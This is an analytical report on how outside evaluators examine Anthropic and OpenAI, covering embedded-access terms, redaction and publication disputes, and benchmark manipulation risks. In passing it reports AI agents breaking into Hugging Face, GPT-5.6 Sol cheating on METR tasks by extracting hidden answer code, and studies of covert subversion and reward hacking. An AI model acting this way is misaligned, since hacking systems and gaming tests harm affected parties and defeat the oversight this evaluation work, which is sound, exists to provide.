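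The terms of the pledges were still far from settled in October. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have softened. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text, and that evaluators could say when it had made major redactions.

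A right to approve reports is editorial control, and it contradicts the plain meaning of Amodei's pledge. Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. That could justify giving the company a chance to correct errors, but it doesn't explain the need for a veto. New evaluators are also likely to have the least bargaining power, so they most need protection from a veto.

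The Frontier Model Forum and the letter are further apart in principle on access. The Forum starts from the minimum access an assessor needs, while the letter starts from the access a senior employee has and then makes exceptions. Under the Forum's approach, an evaluator has to justify each request, which is difficult if she doesn't know what records exist. Altman's pledge was much closer to the letter. OpenAI's November terms moved back towards the Forum's position by tying access to what each evaluation needs, and in many cases let OpenAI approve the evaluators' team members and choose which staff they could speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

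The developers also want to stop secrets from passing between companies. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems a reasonable precaution for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make each one more dependent on a single developer and less able to compare companies.

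### Can a company simply change its mind?

A contract could make a pledge enforceable, for example by giving the evaluator a right to publish after 30 days. Some current contracts mainly bind the evaluator. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and the developer can sue her if she publishes anyway. She probably has no claim if the developer gives her less access than its chief executive publicly promised, unless her contract contains the same promise.

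Anthropic's safety policy is the best evidence of how long voluntary promises last. In 2023, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for the models it was building. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

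That argument may well be right, and it is the prisoner's dilemma again, with public safety at stake as well as profit. It also applies to most voluntary safety promises that slow a company down, including the promise to let evaluators examine a model thoroughly before release. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks, with no exception for competition. But each signatory sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so it can change what the promise requires without formally breaking it.

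Publishing the policy at least let critics compare the two versions and see what had changed. A promise made in an interview or a social media post is easier to abandon quietly. To survive the first evaluation that threatens a major launch, the September pledges probably need precise public terms that several developers adopt together, and someone other than the developers who can penalise a company for leaving.

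## How does evaluation from inside Anthropic and OpenAI work?

Embedded evaluators read a developer's records on the developer's own machines and question its staff. This gives them evidence that an outside tester never sees, but the developer decides which machines they can use and which staff they can question. An emergency forced OpenAI to improvise terms for such work before either it or Anthropic had published any.

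### The Hugging Face investigation

After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, study what the agents had done. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts, the records of what the agents had written and done, and told OpenAI. Reuters reports that a more complete set arrived only on the last visit. The researchers got the extra days because OpenAI invited them back. Without those days, they would have had to base their conclusions on an incomplete record.

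Even six days was too short for three people to read so much material. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concluded that this was "not exactly a complete study". More time would have helped with the reading, but it would have helped less with another problem Greenblatt described, which is that researchers don't yet have a good way to understand what a large group of agents is trying to do.

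OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

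Few evaluators have described the problem of access as frankly as METR. Unlike DeAngelo's accountant, who softens a report to keep a profitable client, METR took no fee from OpenAI. It worried that the next developer with a serious incident might let nobody in. Refusing payment doesn't remove that worry, since even an evaluator with no selfish motive could share it. Readers can't know how METR's report would have differed without it. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would largely remove the worry, because access would no longer be a favour from the developer.

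### The fight over who approves the report

Earlier in the summer, METR could publish about OpenAI only on much stricter terms. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about it. This gave OpenAI editorial control, which METR acknowledged at the top of the post.

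Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received only a broad summary in late October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers couldn't tell whether it had cut a password or an embarrassing finding. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

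Anthropic and OpenAI were by then negotiating how to carry out their September pledges on embedded evaluators. Both reportedly sought strict editorial control at first. When they later answered Reuters' questions, Anthropic claimed a right to approve reports only from new evaluators, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

These positions reflected a fear that embedded staff would carry a company's methods to its rivals. One remedy under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, much as OpenAI had done in the summer. This would protect secrets, but an engineer who thinks the company has hidden a problem is unlikely to say so with a colleague listening. On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

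Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now heads the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators understand, even if nobody says so, that they are expected to give something in return for access. METR had more bargaining power than most evaluators because Anthropic had worked with it for years and had publicly promised to give evaluators access, and few other organisations could have replaced it.

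### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The six may publish their assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication.

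The evaluators cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the design of the network that Anthropic trains). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. For many questions about misbehaviour, the training records probably matter more than the architecture. Withholding the architecture would become a serious problem if a new design let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because evaluators rely heavily on written reasoning.

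The team works separately from the rest of METR to keep Anthropic's secrets from leaking. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation lets METR as a whole keep working with other developers. Barring it from doing so would have made it more dependent on Anthropic.

Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories that it has set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what the passage contained. This is a big improvement on OpenAI's summer pilot for readers, who can at least learn that a dispute exists. But no neutral party reads the passage and settles the dispute.

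METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, gives evaluators employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

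SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report, from August. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review. New evaluators have to show that they can be trusted with secrets, but Anthropic decides whether to promote SecureBio while SecureBio is judging its work, and it can also block the review. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the criteria for promotion and limiting them to competence and confidentiality.

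Anthropic says it wants four things from an embedded evaluator: specialised expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour in a test; independence, with no shares in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish. Only METR seems to meet all four conditions. First-tier evaluators are not free to publish, and Accenture would struggle to count as financially independent because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic says its partnerships with everyone except METR are at an early stage.

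### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. It gave four organisations separate questions instead of admitting one team to look at the company's risks in general. Each organisation gets some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its evaluation needs. These may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training.

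- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI and Apollo call subversion. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
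- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The two intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.
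- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI monitor and debug them.

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do useful safety work, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent check on OpenAI.

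Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must also be documented. These rules should prevent accidental leaks, but they also discourage employees from telling Apollo about things that OpenAI's managers have missed or would prefer to keep quiet.

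**Using what staff say.** Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer, tells an evaluator that two stages of training penalised a model for mentioning cheating. Under Apollo's rule, the evaluator could report this if Larkfield formally attested to it or if she found the penalties in the logs. If Larkfield refused to attest to it and had not given her the logs, she could report only the refusal and how it limited her conclusions.

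There are good reasons for a rule like this. Employees can be wrong, as Anthropic was in 2025 about how its training affected a model's reasoning text, and a formal statement puts the company on record. But a company is least likely to confirm the most damaging testimony. A fairer rule would let the evaluator publish what several employees had told her separately, without naming them, alongside the company's denial.

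**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will disclose the conditions it worked under in its final report, following the AEF-1 standard. Its published terms mention no cooling-off period, so an evaluator could apparently take a job at OpenAI as soon as the pilot ended. The job talks that METR disclosed at Anthropic raise the same concern.

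**Publication.** Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training and the second on its other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two important restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is a very broad category because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one. Outsiders can test a released model, at least with queries, but they depend entirely on embedded evaluators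 to learn about an internal one. This publication ban is probably the most damaging to contestability of all the terms OpenAI's assessors have disclosed.

**Disputes.** Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so some people with authority over OpenAI will see the evidence even if the public does not. The committee's members are independent of OpenAI's management, but they sit on the foundation's board, so they are not neutral judges of a dispute. Transluce has also said it will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This publicity may restrain OpenAI more than the appeals do.

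The two companies' terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, from 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR, and decides which tier each evaluator belongs to | OpenAI chose four organisations, and in many cases approves individual team members |
| Scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices across the company, without customers' data, privileged material or model architecture | Each organisation has its own question, and access to match |
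| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team as colleagues | Apollo may speak about confidential matters only with approved employees |
| Publication | METR needs no approval, but first-tier evaluators do | Assessors reach their own conclusions. Apollo needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say, and Transluce can't report on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential or non-public information. Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
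| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce, none reported for METR or Goodfire |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. The critics' case against OpenAI therefore does not depend on an uncharitable reading of the terms.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. These messages matter because people write them without an auditor in mind. A formal document might record a safety test as a success even though that week's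 messages show that half the team thought it had failed.

The terms METR received also fell short of what it had asked for. In October it had proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. This makes it harder to compare the four assessors' findings and for them to resist a bad condition together.

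Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, before OpenAI dismissed him. He described Altman's promise as "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may hold a grievance over his dismissal, but he knew the work firsthand, and his reading fits the published terms.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for current safety claims.

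This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot. A small team may also be able to answer a narrow question. Four organisations with different methods are less likely than one to overlook a problem. OpenAI's list of resources also includes source code, which could reveal parts of a model's design that Anthropic withholds from METR. But none of this makes the access employee-like, and OpenAI could have said plainly that it was offering something narrower for now.

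The disagreement became public again in early December, this time from inside the programme. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of a single model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's planned initial access, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. According to Chen, the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Infobae, relaying TechCrunch, notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request OpenAI had refused.

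Apollo's first claim is about whether training rewarded subversion, and its third is about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Evidence from one run, even the largest, can't establish either claim in general, because a different stage or an earlier model might have the problem. If Apollo could study only one run, the largest would be a sensible choice, and Apollo could still reach a useful conclusion about it, provided that neither its report nor OpenAI's announcements presented that conclusion as applying to other runs.

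Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Under its terms, Apollo could publish that result and explain why it had reached no conclusion. OpenAI has a reason to avoid that outcome, so Apollo has some bargaining power while the talks continue.

### Can six people cover a company?

Anthropic's terms are better, but the team is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the access but pointed out that the team would also have as much to read as an employee, in risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. They also have to design their own tests while keeping up with this reading. In his experience, two security auditors in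 a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest goes unexamined.

Suppose Larkfield runs 400 internal projects with AI agents, four of which have a serious safety problem, and an embedded team has time to examine 40 projects thoroughly. If the team picks projects at random, it has about a 66 per cent chance of missing all four. Examining 80 projects would reduce this to about 41 per cent. The team would do much better if an employee who knew about one of the four were free to tell the team about it. Anthropic therefore partly makes up for the size of its team by encouraging staff to talk freely, while OpenAI's approved lists make small teams less effective than they could be.

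METR can't easily send more people, since the six are already more than a tenth of its full-time staff. AI agents can help with the reading, though Greenblatt's experience at OpenAI suggests people have to check the results carefully. Krell's test is whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. Until it does, METR's reports will be most reliable about the parts of the company they list as examined.

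### Does it matter that Anthropic chose METR?

Experts told Reuters they were concerned about developers choosing their own evaluators. Other critics compare private AI auditors with accountants who have conflicts of interest, and want governments to regulate instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR refuses company money, which answers part of this objection. But Anthropic selected METR, and the reported terms don't prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a damaging report.

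As of early December, neither the team inside Anthropic nor any of OpenAI's four assessors seems to have published a report. The nearest evidence is a pair of METR reports from 5 November on how fast Anthropic is developing AI. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluation. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published this even though the timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public that same month.

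Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give others "a road map" for going faster.

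The second reason concerns public safety as well as profit, and it may be right. Readers can also use it to test the October terms. Press accounts list customers' data, privileged legal material and model architecture among the categories that Anthropic can redact from the embedded team's reports. The causes of faster research do not obviously belong in any of these. If Anthropic redacts the same kind of material from the team's first report, the categories will have proved less narrow than they sounded.

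### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with the supervision of large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners permanently inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. A frontier developer also knows its own risks better than outsiders do, and an evaluator who is there every week can learn things that an occasional visitor would miss.

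The main weakness of the comparison with bank examiners is that examiners have legal powers and METR's team doesn't. A regulator sends the examiners, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. In the United States, examiners of national banks can question a bank's officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. A bank can't refuse to show them how its trading models work on the ground that they also inspect its competitors. METR's team has only the access that Anthropic has agreed to give, and Anthropic may ignore the team's advice. Krell adds that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. Rotation matters because examiners who share an office with a bank's staff for years tend to become friends with them.

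METR is freer to publish than a bank examiner, whose findings about a particular bank are mostly confidential. But a bank regulator can act on those findings without making them public. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it has to publish for readers who can put pressure on the company. A redaction that would hardly matter in a bank examiner's report could therefore leave METR with no way to get a problem fixed.

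## Who runs the tests, and how can they be run impartially?

Embedded evaluators can learn a great deal about one company, but a customer or regulator can't use their findings to judge whether that company's model is safer than a rival's. That comparison requires running the same test on both models under the same rules. Evaluators often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models. Running a benchmark involves several jobs, and a party with a stake in the result can distort the score through any of them. That party is usually a developer, but it could also be an evaluator that hopes for more access or a government that favours its own industry.

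| Job | What an interested party can do | Rule that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | Choose tasks that suit its model, or leave out a danger it would rather not find | Publish how the writers chose the tasks, and who paid them |
| Holding the answers | Train or tune its model on them | Hide the tasks and answers from every developer |
| Running the model | Try many versions and keep the best score | Allow equal numbers of attempts, and log the version behind each score |
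| Choosing the harness (the software that sets a model's tools and memory) | Pick the one that flatters its model | Fix the harness in advance, or report each harness separately |
| Scoring | Settle doubtful cases in its own favour | Fix the scoring rules in advance |
| Publishing | Hold back bad results, or quietly change figures | Allow nobody to withdraw a result, and log every correction |

The test itself may also contain mistakes, so the people who take it need a way to appeal.

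### Holding the answers: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these arrangements, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

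Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer that has the answers can benefit without training on them, for example by checking which of several versions of its model scores best, and OpenAI's competitors took the same test without that advantage.

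Epoch's main remedy was to hold back the solutions to 50 problems. Outsiders can compare a model's score on those 50 with its score on the other 250, but this is a weak way to detect cheating. If an honest model solves half of all the problems, the two scores could differ by 15 percentage points by chance, so only a large gap would be suspicious. OpenAI would also have the 50 problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch promised to tell future contributors and the public about funding and access from the start, which would at least let rivals object before the scores came out.

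### Counting the attempts: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns these votes into scores much as chess federations rate players. Its operators, later called LMArena and now Arena, also let developers enter unreleased models anonymously. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper's conference version adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

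A developer can gain from this even if its variants are all equally good. Every score contains some error because it comes from a limited number of votes. A single model's score is too high about as often as it is too low, but the highest of 27 scores is probably too high. On average, it exceeds the true value by about two standard deviations of the error.

| Equally good variants tested | Average exaggeration of the best score | In points, if σ = 5 | In points, if σ = 11 |
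|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 | 25 |

The two values of σ come from the two sides of the dispute. To test the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a σ of roughly 11. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fits a σ of about 5.

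Arena also said that the exaggeration soon disappears because new users keep voting. It would disappear at once if the published score used only votes cast after the release. If Arena pools old votes with new ones, the exaggeration shrinks more slowly. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would still leave about three-fifths of the original exaggeration.

Fresh votes do not remove the advantage of testing many variants when the variants really differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them, and some of that gap may have been real. Singh and colleagues simulated choosing among such variants, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the spread they had assumed was arbitrary, and argued that a good benchmark should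 help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for a development tool, but in a public ranking, a company that can try 27 variants has an advantage over one that tries a single model. The company with more variants also collects more of the voters' questions, which it can use for training.

The two sides disagree about whether developers had an equal opportunity to test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so in early 2025 and concluded that only some developers knew they could enter several models. Arena said that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several if Arena had capacity. Many of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

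Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once. They suggested a limit of three. LMArena's policy of September 2025 did neither. It introduced a public log of changes in method and marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. But developers could still withdraw an unreleased model, and only they received its results. The software developer Simon Willison had complained that hiding the discarded scores also hid how well companies were doing at building useful models. If Arena won't publish those scores, it could at least publish the number of variants each developer tested, so that readers could use a table like the one above to judge how much luck might have helped.

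### Choosing the harness: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores better if it needs few moves compared with a human player. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and used the same deliberately simple harness for every company's models.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected to that harness because it deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products to keep the reasoning and summarise long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

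Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model with both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning turned off, so the harness made more difference than the reasoning setting.

Both scores are valid. The standard harness shows how models from different companies perform under identical conditions, while OpenAI's features show what Astra can do with the support its developer designed for it. A customer may care more about the higher score. But when each model has its own harness, the comparison also reflects how much work went into the harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness built by the chip company Nvidia took Anthropic's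 Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

OpenAI's launch summary said that Astra had reached 99.9 per cent, without naming the harness in that sentence. News reports, including The Next Web's, then compared this with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. The comparison was misleading because Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which was still a huge improvement.

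ARC Prize handled the dispute well. It published the scores and costs of all twelve runs, six with each harness, and promised to label the harness in future rankings. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI's 99.9 per cent was the best of six scores, and that choosing it made little difference because the lowest was 96.7. Larger differences between the standard runs deserve more caution. Astra scored lower with low reasoning (17.5 per cent) than with none (35.2 per cent), but ARC Prize does each run only once, so readers can't tell how much of that difference was chance.

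### When the test is wrong: SWE-bench

The two coding benchmarks in the next dispute, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, test whether models can fix bugs or add features in real software. Automated tests check whether the new code works. OpenAI made the Verified set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 of them. One check, for example, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so it failed programs that worked. If all 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest honest score would be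 about 84 per cent (418 out of 500), and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

Models could also pass an unfair check by reproducing an answer from their training data. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or solutions, evidently because they had been trained on them. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

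OpenAI had an interest in these findings, since a faulty test can make its models look worse than they are. In the Verified audit, it examined only problems that its own model had trouble with, which is an efficient way to find checks that reject good answers but will miss many that accept bad ones. The Pro audit partly corrected for this, as the engineers reported that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark was a check that let incomplete work pass. OpenAI's interest is a reason to look for faults it missed, but it doesn't justify dismissing the reported faults, because OpenAI also published examples that other people can verify.

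OpenAI could find these faults because the tasks were public, which is also how the answers got into training data. An administrator that keeps its tasks hidden can have outside experts check them confidentially, and can publish each set after replacing it.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR faced a harder scoring problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

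| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A developer that wanted to show its model was below a danger threshold would prefer the first figure, and one that wanted to impress customers might prefer the last. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work it was given, but the score then misses the model's skill at finding hidden answers, which could be dangerous elsewhere. Even discarding the attempts, which sounds neutral, left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so long tasks were already scarce.

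METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It had a standard rule before the test, so OpenAI could not choose the figure afterwards. METR also published the alternatives, so readers could see how much depended on that rule. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so this part of the judgement relied on the company under test.

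### Corrections and appeals

Developers can also change figures after publishing them. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's listed rate of false statements went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back again. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then rose to 83. Some edits favoured competitors, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points. It would take developers very little effort to explain what changed whenever they revise a figure, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that they should have to.

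Administrators also need to apply each correction to everyone. Suppose Larkfield and Brackwell, the invented rivals, each solve 100 of 200 tasks, and Larkfield complains that 20 of the tasks it failed are broken. If the administrator drops them only for Larkfield, its score rises from 50 to 56 per cent, and it moves ahead of Brackwell only because it complained. A fair procedure would let anyone report a fault, have someone with no stake in the result decide, and then rescore every model, including old ones. The administrator should also check some tasks that nobody complained about, since developers rarely report mistakes that help them.

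### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared companies' face recognition software for more than two decades and follows most of the rules above. Developers anywhere in the world can take part for free. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, they sign an agreement, adapt their software to a published interface, check it with a package from NIST, and send it encrypted. NIST then runs the software itself, so a developer can't choose a special harness or give its program extra help during the test.

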